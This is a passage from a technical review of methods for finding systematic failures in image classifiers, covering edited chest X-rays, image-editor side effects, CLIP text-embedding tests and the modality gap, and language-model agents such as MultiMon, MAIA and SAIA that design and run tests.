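| Task | Classifier | Ordinary test set | Edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Shortcut available | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Comparison | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Shortcut available | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Comparison | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The comparison classifiers make this much stronger evidence than the first classifiers' drop alone. If the edits had left visible damage or traces of disease, the comparison classifiers should have failed too, but they labelled most of the edited X-rays correctly. The pneumothorax result is less certain because the comparison classifier also lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this loss to a milder form of the same shortcut, but imperfect edits could also explain it.

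They also tested how well the edits preserve anatomy by adding fluid to X-rays of healthy lungs and having a separate model outline the lungs. The model's outlines scored 95.5 for the original X-rays on the Dice scale, where 100 is a perfect match with the correct outline. The outlines scored 93.9 for RadEdit's images but only about 80 for LANCE's, because LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs.

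*RoentMod* (2025) adds diseases to X-rays instead of removing them, and had radiologists review the edited images. Training on a mix of edited and real X-rays improved a classifier on five of six conditions in an outside dataset. This suggests that at least some of the shortcuts found with the edited X-rays also mattered in other X-rays.

Masks don't help with changes that affect the whole image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, give age and camera position as examples, and argue that ordinary prompts only reproduce the correlations in the training data. They train a generator, RadCF, that takes attributes such as age and sex as separate inputs. They test whether an edit that changes nothing returns the same image, whether reversing an edit restores the original, and whether other classifiers detect only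 the intended change. After RadCF changed the direction of the X-ray, these classifiers identified the new direction in 99.6% of cases and the patient's original sex in 94.8%. They identified the original effusion status in only 72.6%, although some of the misses may be classifier errors.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, compared edited X-rays with real ones. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner, then measured how performance changed when they edited the test images to look as if they came from another make. They also measured the change on real X-rays from the other scanner, matched for the patients' age and for how many had pneumonia. The two changes correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of several simple alterations such as sharpening.

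That correlation is weak evidence that the method can tell which classifiers cope best. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, so a method that predicts only those directions will still show a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.49. With nine classifiers per scanner, a method that separated the two scanners perfectly but ranked the classifiers on each at random would score about 0.53. The edits for patient sex did better, with a τ of 0.70. For mammograms, the edits nearly always predicted the right direction of change but underestimated its size, and on one scanner they were hardly more accurate than a change of brightness curve. The generator also had to learn from images taken with the target scanner, so the method can't test a scanner that nobody has used yet.

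### What current editors change by accident

Image editors have improved greatly since LANCE, but testers still have to check the edits. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) use two recent editors, FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, to test vision-language models in *EDCT-Bench*. They ask a model a question about an image, then edit the detail that the model cites in its explanation. In one example, a model identified a tennis racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model still answered "racket" and mentioned strings.

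A program outlines the target object and counts the pixels that changed. It accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside. If an edit fails, the editor tries once more, which succeeds for about a fifth of the failures, and Ding and colleagues exclude the rest. The check agreed with one human judge on 90% of the edits and with another on 95%. But a confounding detail such as a road sign may cover much less than 30% of the background, so an edit could change it and still pass.

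The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed consistent with the edited pictures in about 60% of cases. Switching between two good image editors changed its score by about one percentage point, while switching the language model that extracted the details and judged the answers changed it by six to eight points.

*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) tests separately whether image editors make the requested change and whether they leave the rest of the picture alone. Its tasks include marking the point where two lines cross and filling in a particular shape. Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) made the right change in 53.0% of cases and passed both checks in 48.7%, so about one in 12 of its correct changes came with damage elsewhere in the picture. Other editors did far worse, with FLUX models passing both checks in only about 11% of cases. These tasks differ from editing photographs, but the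 results suggest that editors fail to make the requested change more often than they damage the rest of the picture.

Counting pixels also doesn't show whether a change matters. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a language model to write roughly five yes-or-no questions for each edit, some about what should have changed and some about what should not. It accepts the edit only if a vision-language model answers all of them correctly. This can catch a small but important change if one of the questions covers it.

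### Artefacts, and pictures too close to the original

Even an edit that changes only the intended object leaves traces of processing. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) examines this problem in programs that detect faked photographs. Such a program can seem to recognise a replaced background when it is reacting to the processing, so the researchers compare edited photographs with controls given matching processing. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to find these traces, but their errors could still depend on them.

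*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) applies a control similar to LANCE's redrawn photographs to tests of vision-language models. An image model edits a scene, for instance by changing the number of legs on an animal, and also redraws the unedited scene, so both pictures carry its traces. The control works only if the edit adds no further artefacts. The researchers had to reject many of the edited images. Some were ambiguous or of poor quality, but the pattern of rejections is consistent with image generators tending to produce familiar arrangements. If so, editing is least reliable for the unusual cases that testers most want to see.

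Another objection is that edited pictures stay close to existing photographs. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed 44 seals in 15 new settings each and found that a seal detector missed only 42 of the 660 resulting images. However, the detector had already recognised all 44 originals, so the test left out any seal whose pose or size made it hard to detect. The 660 images also include offices and cities, where the detector missed almost none. On beaches, where seals live, it missed 32%, partly because sand sometimes hid the animal.

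Changing one thing at a time can miss failures that appear only when several things change together, such as ViT-B/16 mistaking an orange minivan for a snowplow. A tester could make several edits in sequence, as Ding and colleagues do with two, but any accidental change made by the first edit would carry over into the next.

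## Testing with text embeddings alone

The methods described so far all test a classifier on pictures, which someone has to find, generate or edit and then check. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) describes DrML, a method that instead uses text to test classifiers built on CLIP's image vectors. An engineer first trains a small classifier on the vectors of labelled photographs. To test it, she embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a cow on a beach" with CLIP's text encoder and gives the classifier the resulting vector in place of an image vector. If the classifier predicts "horse", she counts an error.

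Sentences take almost no effort to produce, and they can describe combinations of attributes that nobody has photographed. Using them also avoids the errors that arise when an image generator draws the wrong object. But the test is only useful if the classifier classifies a sentence as it would the photographs it describes. CLIP's training doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes matching images and texts more similar than mismatched ones.

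### Why a sentence can stand in for a photograph

CLIP scales every vector to length 1, but images and texts occupy separate regions, so even a photograph and its caption lie some distance apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Mind the Gap* and named the distance between the two regions the modality gap. In their account, each encoder maps everything into a narrow cone even before training. The two cones point in different directions, and training keeps them apart.

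The gap does no harm if it is the same for every pair and the classifier ignores it. Let x be the vector of an image and y the vector of its caption, and suppose that x = y + g, with the same gap vector g for every pair. A linear classifier has a vector of weights w for each class, and the class's score for an image is w·x. Then

w·x = w·(y + g) = w·y + w·g.

If w is orthogonal to g, the last term is zero and w·x = w·y, so the photograph and its caption get the same score.

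Zhang and colleagues prove that training produces such weights under two further conditions. The first is that all image vectors have the same component along g, so that this component can't help to tell one image from another. The second is that the image vectors average to zero in all the other directions. Their proof uses a quadratic loss, which penalises the squared difference between the scores and their targets, with targets that average to zero for each class. Under these conditions, the loss contains the term

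τ²‖Wg‖²,

where W holds the weights of all the classes and τ measures how far the images lie along g. No other part of the loss gets smaller when Wg differs from zero, and the proof also includes a penalty on large weights, so the best classifier has Wg = 0.

Without the second condition, the classifier could use its weights along g to cancel out the average of the images. Sentences have a different component along g, so the same weights would shift their scores by the wrong amount. The proof doesn't cover classifiers with a hidden layer, although Zhang and colleagues test those too.

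They measured the gap on COCO, whose photographs come with captions written by people.

| CLIP on COCO | Single image-caption pairs | Class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap | 1.18 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |
| Cosine with the average gap | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |

The gap's length hardly varies, but its direction does. At a cosine of 0.70, only about half of the squared length of a typical pair's gap lies along the common direction, compared with about 88% for class averages. Treating the gap as constant is therefore inaccurate for a single photograph and its caption, but much more accurate for averages over many pairs.

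Zhang and colleagues report that the other two conditions also hold, with an average of 0.00 for each. For the first, they measured the cosine between the gap and each image's deviation from the average image. Deviations in opposite directions cancel out, so the average would be near zero even if the condition did not hold. The small spread of 0.06 is better evidence, though a random direction in CLIP's 512 dimensions would give about 0.04.

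The second condition is more doubtful. With the part along the gap removed, the average image vector had reported coordinates of 0.00 ± 0.02. A vector with 512 coordinates of about 0.02 has a length of about 0.45, nearly half that of a complete image vector.

A simple correction removes the need for both conditions. During training, the program subtracts the average image vector from every image vector. During testing, it subtracts the average text vector from every text vector. If x = y + g for every pair, the two averages also differ by g, so

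x − mean(x) = y − mean(y),

and the classifier receives the same input either way. The two averages need to come from images and texts with similar content, however. If most of the photographs show cows on grass and half of the sentences describe cows on beaches, the averages will differ by part of the beach as well as by the gap.

### How well predictions carry over

To test the idea directly, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs, then tested them on captions. They scored the results by macro F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects detected for each kind, then averages the scores over all 80. They also measured how often the classifiers gave the same answer for a photograph and its caption.

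| Classifier | Macro F1, photographs | Macro F1, captions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 4.4 | 4.4 | 86.4% |
| Linear | 67.9 | 54.3 | 96.4% |
| Linear, means subtracted | 67.8 | 61.7 | 98.4% |
| One hidden layer | 71.6 | 61.4 | 97.9% |
| One hidden layer, means subtracted | 71.3 | 63.6 | 98.1% |

The 96.4% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because even a classifier with random weights agreed with itself 86.4% of the time. Agreement counts all 80 answers for each photograph, and most of the objects are absent from any one photograph. A classifier that always answered "absent" would score 100%. The 3.6% disagreement is about three answers per photograph, which is a lot when most photographs show only a few of the 80 objects.

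The F1 scores show the loss more clearly. The linear classifier dropped from 67.9 on photographs to 54.3 on captions, still far above the random score of 4.4. Subtracting the means recovered about half of the loss. It would have recovered nothing if the weights had been orthogonal to a constant gap. Some of the remaining loss is probably due to incomplete captions, since a person describing a kitchen won't mention every object in it.

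On ImageNet the difference went the other way. A linear classifier got 70.9% of photographs right but 85.2% of sentences, which Zhang and colleagues made by putting the class names into 80 standard templates, such as "a blurry photo of a". The sentences are easier because they name the object, even when they describe the photo as blurry. A classifier's error rate on sentences therefore doesn't estimate its error rate on photographs. At most, a tester can hope that the subgroups with the worst results on sentences also have the worst results on photographs.

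### Ranking subgroups

DrML starts from a list of attributes, much as PromptAttack does. A program combines them into sentences, records the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, and ranks the subgroups by their average probability. It then merges similar subgroups into larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three classifiers with known weaknesses. The first learned from Waterbirds, where 95% of the training photographs of each kind of bird show it against its usual background. The second classified gender in portraits from FairFace. The researchers resampled its training set to match the population of Montana, so 92.8% of the portraits showed White people and only 0.3% showed Black people. The third learned to tell triangles from squares in dSpritesV, a set of computer-drawn shapes, but its training images contained only orange triangles and green squares.

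They then measured how closely performance on sentences correlated with performance on the datasets' own images across subgroups. For comparison, they repeated this using pictures from a text-to-image model instead of sentences. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Test cases for each subgroup | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generated image | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
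| 20 generated images | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1 list of attributes, scored right or wrong | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The same list, scored by probability | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Attributes in a more fluent phrase | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| The same phrase in 80 templates | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

For all three classifiers, text with the best wording predicted the results on real images better than 20 generated images did, even though the text method uses no test images. But the comparison is dated, because the generator was an early latent diffusion model from 2022. It made mistakes such as giving a bird lobster claws for a head and producing pictures of Moscow for the prompt "red square". Using more than 20 images might also have helped, since going from one image to 20 raised the FairFace correlation from 0.34 to 0.54.

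The correlation on FairFace also depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. The simplest prompts listed the age, race and gender, separated by commas, and their results had a correlation of only 0.10 with those on real portraits. Scoring by probability raised this to 0.18. Putting "a photo of a" before the same words raised it to 0.70, although the meaning hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues took this wording from standard practice with CLIP, so they probably didn't choose it to fit the results. But a tester with no photographs can't measure the correlation, so she can't tell whether her own wording would give one closer to 0.10 or 0.70.

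Other work confirms that CLIP is sensitive to wording. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a dog that CLIP labels correctly when the options are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but incorrectly when they are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog". They report that changing the template can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%. Rewording mostly moves a text vector in directions that separate one text from another, and moves it little along the gap between image and text vectors. Subtracting a constant shifts both wordings equally, so it can't remove the effect from a linear classifier's scores.

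### What the rankings found

The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues predicted from text were close to the truth for some subgroups and far off for others.

| Subgroup | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on the dataset's images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
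| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

For Waterbirds, the text predictions were good enough to replace a test of these broad groups on photographs. For FairFace, the text predictions correctly placed accuracy lowest for Black people and highest for White people among the four groups listed, but reversed the order of the other two. The differences were small, with accuracies on real portraits between 90% and 96%.

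Pink triangles are a false discovery, because the classifier labelled 98.6% of pictures of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues count them as a correct find because the training data contained none. But a subgroup can be missing from the training data without causing errors. Red triangles were missing too, and the classifier got nearly all of them right. Someone who trusted the text embeddings would expect the classifier to do no better than guessing on pink triangles, and might collect pictures of them to fix a problem that didn't exist.

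The ranking still put the two real failures first, but the text results don't show a tester where to stop checking. Plain coloured shapes are also a hard case for CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the internet. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's encoders may represent unfamiliar inputs badly, and that some features, such as texture and orientation, are hard to put into words. Their claim to better coverage is fair, since Domino missed failures that were absent from the photographs it searched.

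DrML can also estimate how much each attribute influences the classifier, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. For an attribute a from a list A of n attributes, the influence on a class is

s(a) = Σ_F [ |F|! (n − |F| − 1)! / n! ] · [ p(F ∪ {a}) − p(F) ],

where F runs over every set of the other attributes and p is the average probability of the class on sentences with those attributes. The formula measures how much the probability changes when a joins each set, then averages these changes.

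Suppose there are only two attributes, "ocean" and "flying", and the probability of "waterbird" is 0.40 with neither, 0.70 with "ocean", 0.50 with "flying" and 0.90 with both. Adding "ocean" raises the probability by 0.30 without "flying" and by 0.40 with it, so its influence is the average, 0.35.

In the real test, "ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, while "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. The background shouldn't affect the answer, so the classifier is wrongly relying on it. Kim and colleagues had also found "bamboo forest" when they captioned misclassified photographs of waterbirds. Their result supports the text-based one because it came from real errors. For the shapes, "orange" raised the probability of "triangle" by 0.37 and "green" lowered it by 0.33, as expected from the training data. "Pink" lowered it by 0.12, which Zhang and colleagues present as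 an interesting bias towards squares. But the classifier's near-perfect results on pictures of pink triangles show no sign of such a bias.

### Whether the gap is constant

Mistakes like the pink triangles would be surprising if image and text embeddings differed only by a constant, so it matters how well this assumption holds. The best theoretical support comes from Chowers and colleagues. They start with images in one tight cluster and texts in another, which is roughly how CLIP begins training. The training loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the others. At first, the push is stronger than the pull for the texts nearest the image cluster, and weaker for those furthest away. The texts therefore move to about the same position along the gap, and so do the images. After that, if each text competes about equally for the images, the pull and the push along the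 gap cancel out. Training then lines up the pairs in every other direction but leaves the gap unchanged, which produces the constant, orthogonal gap that DrML relies on.

This is only approximately true of real models. Chowers and colleagues find that the gap is not completely orthogonal to the images and texts, so they remove the part that isn't orthogonal before moving the two groups together.

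Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025), in *AIR*, provide strong evidence against an exactly constant gap. If it were constant, it would cancel out when one subtracts one concept from another. For concepts a and b,

x_b − x_a = (y_b + g) − (y_a + g) = y_b − y_a.

The step from one class to another should therefore have the same direction for images as for texts. Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch as 1 minus the cosine between the image step and the text step, using the average image vector for each class. They found a clear mismatch in eight models and six datasets, and it tended to grow with the distance between the concepts. The mismatch was 0.285 from a Scottish terrier to a Bernese mountain dog and 0.576 from a grey wolf to a Bernese mountain dog.

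These figures don't contradict the cosine of 0.94 that Zhang and colleagues found for class averages. A gap of length 0.88 with that cosine departs from the common direction by about 0.3. This is small compared with the gap but may not be small compared with the distance between two classes, which a classifier depends on. Liu and colleagues' result is partly reassuring for DrML, because the subgroups of one class are usually closer together than two different classes. But they compared classes rather than attributes within a class, so they didn't measure the mismatch between "cow" and "cow on a beach".

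Subtracting the means removes only the constant part of the gap. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) separates the distance between the centres of the images and the texts from the mismatch that remains after centring, measured as the average cosine distance between matching images and texts. In one comparison, the distance between the centres fell by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020, while the remaining mismatch stayed at 0.685. If the gap were constant, that mismatch would be close to zero. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also warns that the centres can coincide without the pairs lining up. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), a correction based on the means retrieved matching pairs better than a more elaborate method, but it left images and texts with different distributions.

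Averaging over many templates would reduce the mismatch if it were random. Some earlier work modeled the gap as a constant plus random noise, but *COMET* (2026) finds that it has structure, though in models of sound and text rather than images. If the same is true of CLIP, some subgroups will have errors in the same direction under every template, and averaging won't help.

A tester also can't assume that measurements from one CLIP model apply to another. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports results for versions of CLIP fine-tuned with different values of temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the training loss separates good matches from poor ones. The distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings was 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.007 at a temperature of 1. The effect of a correction can also vary between datasets. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally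 but not Uni-modally* (2025), a linear map narrowed the gap on three datasets but widened it slightly on a fourth.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap and whether closing it helps. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations ranging from the starting weights to mismatched training pairs, and cites experiments in which narrowing the gap after training made a model less useful. Chowers and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss of accuracy when they moved the text embeddings only in directions orthogonal to the differences between them. As of July 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still says that a mechanistic explanation is lacking.

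### Classifiers that were not built on CLIP

Most image classifiers can't accept a CLIP vector at all. A ResNet-50, for example, turns a photograph into its own list of features, and its last layer picks a label from those. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, bridge the difference with an adapter, a small network that turns CLIP's vector for an image into the features that the tested classifier would compute for it. If f(x) is the classifier's features for photograph x, c(x) is CLIP's vector and T is the adapter, training minimises the average of

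| f(x) − T(c(x)) |

over a set of photographs. The photographs need no labels, because the classifier itself supplies the targets. To test a sentence, the program passes its CLIP text vector through the adapter and then through the classifier's own last layer.

Errors can now come from the adapter as well as from the modality gap. Jiang and colleagues measured the combined effect on Waterbirds and two other datasets. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, and NICO++ shows broad categories, such as mammals, in unusual surroundings. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on sentences describing a group and the classifier's accuracy on photographs of that group.

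| Adapter | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 5.2 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| One hidden layer, means subtracted | 6.4 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Two hidden layers | 10.6 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| Two hidden layers, means subtracted | 11.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 |
| Linear, means subtracted | 40.3 | 29.3 | 64.8 |

No adapter was best on all three. Subtracting the means, which had helped on COCO, made the match slightly worse in four of the six comparisons and far better in one. A tester would need labelled photographs of the subgroups to choose a version, but the method is supposed to make such photographs unnecessary. On NICO++, even the best adapter was off by 17.6 points on average, more than the 11.6 points by which the classifier's accuracy fell in unusual surroundings. The sentences therefore couldn't have measured that failure, though they might still have ranked it correctly.

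DrML needs a person to list the attributes, but Jiang and colleagues took theirs from text written by the language model Llama 2. For blond hair, their method flagged "man" and "beard", which point to the known weakness on blond men. It also flagged "blue" and "grin", which may be noise. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some results made no sense and had to be filtered by hand, and that accuracy wasn't low on the photographs that best matched some of the flagged attributes.

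Jiang and colleagues scored the method by taking the ten photographs that CLIP matched best to a flagged attribute and counting how many belonged to a known failure. The average share was 95% on Waterbirds, 100% on CelebA and 56% on NICO++. FACTS, a method that searches labelled photographs, scored 100%, 100% and 62%. These scores give little information about false discoveries, because the method could flag up to 36 attributes per class and only the best match for each known failure counted.

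Jiang and colleagues' method showed its clearest advantage over Domino when they removed every image of a bird in front of the unusual background from the Waterbirds validation set. Their method's score stayed at 95%, while Domino's fell from 100% to 75%. Random choice would score 50%.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, map in the opposite direction, from an ordinary classifier's features into CLIP's space. They use an affine map, which multiplies the features by a matrix W and adds a constant b, and fit it on ImageNet's training photographs by minimising the average of

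‖Wᵀf(x) + b − c(x)‖².

A tester can then compare the mapped features of any photograph with the text vector for "in a tree" or "red food". This comparison shows what the features contain, but not what label the classifier would give to a sentence, because the classifier's last layer works only on the classifier's own features. Testing with sentences requires the reverse map, from CLIP's vectors to the classifier's features. Moayeri and colleagues found the reverse map less effective, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than most classifiers' features. The poor results of Jiang and colleagues with a linear adapter are consistent with that explanation.

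Simple maps into CLIP's space worked well for many concepts. Given 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels chose the right one 85% of the time. On colours, most networks did better than CLIP. But on handwritten and printed digits, most were barely better than chance, probably because reading digits does little to help recognise ImageNet's classes. Moayeri and colleagues also note that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation. This seriously limits sentence tests in medicine, because "a collapsed lung without a chest drain" may get nearly the same vector as "a collapsed lung with a chest drain".

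Such maps can still suggest where to look for failures. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, whose photographs come from people's homes, and found that ObjectNet's images were much closer to the word "indoors" than ImageNet's. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same type of map to explain individual decisions. It isolates the features that led a classifier to its answer, maps them into CLIP's space and finds the closest phrases among candidates from a language model and a vision-language model. Such a phrase could serve as a failure description to test.

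## Letting a language model propose and run the tests

In most of the methods described so far, a person or a fixed program tests the failure descriptions. The language model in *LADDER* suggests causes for errors in labelled data, and the one in *LANCE* rewrites captions, but neither model receives the test results and revises its output.

Some researchers think the language model should act as the experimenter, forming a hypothesis, requesting images to test it, studying the scores and revising the hypothesis. The main argument is that the best next test depends on the last result. If a classifier misses dogs in snow, a good experimenter will try dogs on white sand to find out whether the snow matters or only the pale background. PromptAttack can't adapt its tests this way because it fixes its prompts in advance. People using AdaVision can, but they have to direct every round themselves.

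### Sentences that CLIP treats as alike

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) give the language model part of this job. Their program, MultiMon, looks for failures of CLIP's text encoder, which many text-to-image models use to process prompts. It searches for what they call erroneous agreement, where two sentences describe different scenes but get nearly the same vector. A text-to-image model that uses the encoder will then draw nearly the same picture for both, so at least one picture must be wrong. MultiMon can find these pairs without labels or images.

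MultiMon compares every pair of sentences (a, b) in a large collection. Let C be CLIP's text encoder and R a second encoder, DistilRoBERTa, trained only on text. The program keeps the 150 pairs with the highest

cos(C(a), C(b)), subject to cos(R(a), R(b)) < 0.7.

One such pair might be "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". A language model receives the 150 pairs and names the general patterns in them. GPT-4 then writes 82 new pairs for each pattern, and a pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. The table gives each pattern's success rate by the language model that named it. A dash means the model didn't name that pattern.

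| Difference that CLIP misses | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Quantifiers, such as "few" and "many" | 98.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Past, present or future | 96.2% | 98.7% | – |
| Who does what to whom | 91.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Presence or absence of an object | 91.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Spatial relations | 89.6% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Subtle differences in meaning | 86.6% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
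| Numbers | 72.0% | – | 68.5% |
| Near-synonyms | 65.9% | – | 56.1% |
| Intensity of an action | 62.5% | 64.6% | 42.3% |
| Subject's identity, such as age or gender | 62.2% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Action or state | 41.5% | 59.8% | – |
| Attributes, such as colour or size | 35.3% | – | 18.4% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 47.9% | – |

The check was useful because GPT-4's idea about homonyms failed almost completely. But badly written test sentences can also cause a low rate. When Claude wrote the new pairs from GPT-4's description of the homonym problem, the success rate rose to 51.1%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs for quantifiers, the rate fell from 98.7% to zero. A high rate can also be misleading. Two near-synonyms should have similar vectors, so some of the successes in that row may not be model failures.

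Tong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to guess CLIP's failures without giving it any sentence pairs. It named only two of the 14 patterns, and its guesses had an average success rate of 29.3%, compared with about 71% for the patterns it named from the pairs. A language model's general knowledge was a poor substitute for examples of the encoder's errors.

To test whether these failures affect generated images, two of the researchers judged images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and Midjourney 5.1 without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% for a version that showed GPT-4 random sentence pairs instead of pairs that CLIP confuses. About 70% of 27 prompts also failed on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, which use other encoders, but Tong and colleagues took those prompts from their paper's figures, so they probably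 weren't typical.

These are failures of image generators, but they matter for testing classifiers because an experimenter often needs the same scene without some object, and negation is what CLIP handles worst.

### An agent with tools

MultiMon runs its steps once, so the language model does not search for a better pattern when one fails the check. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, which works in a loop. MAIA is an *agent*, a language model that can run other programs and use their output to decide what to do next.

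MAIA uses GPT-4V, which accepts images as well as text. GPT-4V writes short Python programs that can fetch the 15 ImageNet validation photographs to which the tested model responds most strongly, generate images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or edit images with InstructPix2Pix. It can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the images. The second copy isn't given the purpose of the experiment, to guard against *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret results as support for what one already believes.

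Most of the experiments concern single neurons, the units of a network, each of which responds to certain features of an image. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew, such as one that responds to a dog only when there is a leash. They compared MAIA with MILAN, an older program that describes a fixed set of photographs in one pass, and with human experts who had the same tools as MAIA. Human judges, choosing the more accurate description, preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and MAIA's to the experts' 53%. But they preferred the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time, so the near tie between MAIA and the experts may overstate how well MAIA did. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

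A second experiment is closer to the search for systematic failures. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on generated pictures of four dog breeds, each linked to a particular kind of background, then tested it on pictures with the backgrounds changed. MAIA examined 50 of the ResNet's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those 22 neurons.

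| Neurons used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| 22 chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a statistical method | 75.7% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| Chosen with GPT-4V, from photographs only | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen statistically, using balanced data | 86.5% |

GPT-4V did no better than chance when it could only look at photographs but much better when it could run experiments, which is good evidence that the experiments helped. MAIA also did nearly as well as the method that used balanced data, in which breed and background are uncorrelated, although MAIA had no such data.

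There is less evidence on classifier failures themselves. Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to look for settings in which a ResNet-152 gives an ImageNet class a low probability. They call this search exploratory and say it found only broad categories of failure. For some classes, such as flagpoles, MAIA reported no preference.

The tools also limited the agent. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a flag when MAIA's prompt specified a flagpole without one, as MultiMon's results on negation would suggest. The researchers therefore instructed MAIA to write prompts that named a replacement, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 improved the results. Even so, the researchers warn that MAIA needs human supervision, because it was prone to confirmation bias and based conclusions on small samples.

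### One run, from first guess to verdict

MAIA decides when to stop. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a test that the agent's conclusion must pass before it can stop. Its agent, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main text names Flux.1-dev as the image generator, but the appendix names DALL·E 3.

In one run, SAIA looks for features that make a teddy bear detector more or less confident when a teddy bear is present. It has tools to fetch the highest-scoring photographs, list hypotheses, and generate or edit pictures to test each one. After several experiments, it concludes that the detector gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings.

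A separate copy of Claude then writes 20 prompts. Ten describe teddy bears in educational settings and should score high, while the other ten describe them elsewhere and should score low. The generator draws the pictures and the model scores them. In this run, the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, whether or not the scene looked educational.

The program sends SAIA all the pictures and scores, together with the ten photographs that scored highest, and prompts it for new hypotheses. SAIA narrows "educational settings" to "child interaction" and starts another round of experiments. It stops when the average scores of the two sets of pictures are far enough apart. If no hypothesis has passed after ten rounds, it returns the one that came closest.

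Most runs end after two to four rounds. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes a detector that favours teddy bears shown with young people. If this run tested that detector, the agent's first conclusion was wrong but plausible, and its revised conclusion was nearly right.

### How much revision helps

That benchmark has 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 types, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model has one part that detects an object, such as a bird, and another that checks for an attribute, such as a beach. If the attribute is missing, the model lowers the detection score. Metzen and colleagues planted errors in CLIP in a similar way.

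Li and colleagues tested each description on 20 newly generated pictures, measuring how often it correctly predicted a high or low score. They compared SAIA with a version of MAIA that used the same language model and tools, and with the best description from a group of ten such agents. SAIA's average accuracy rose over the rounds and ended above both. Since most SAIA runs take only two to four rounds, its lead over the ten agents can't be due to more attempts.

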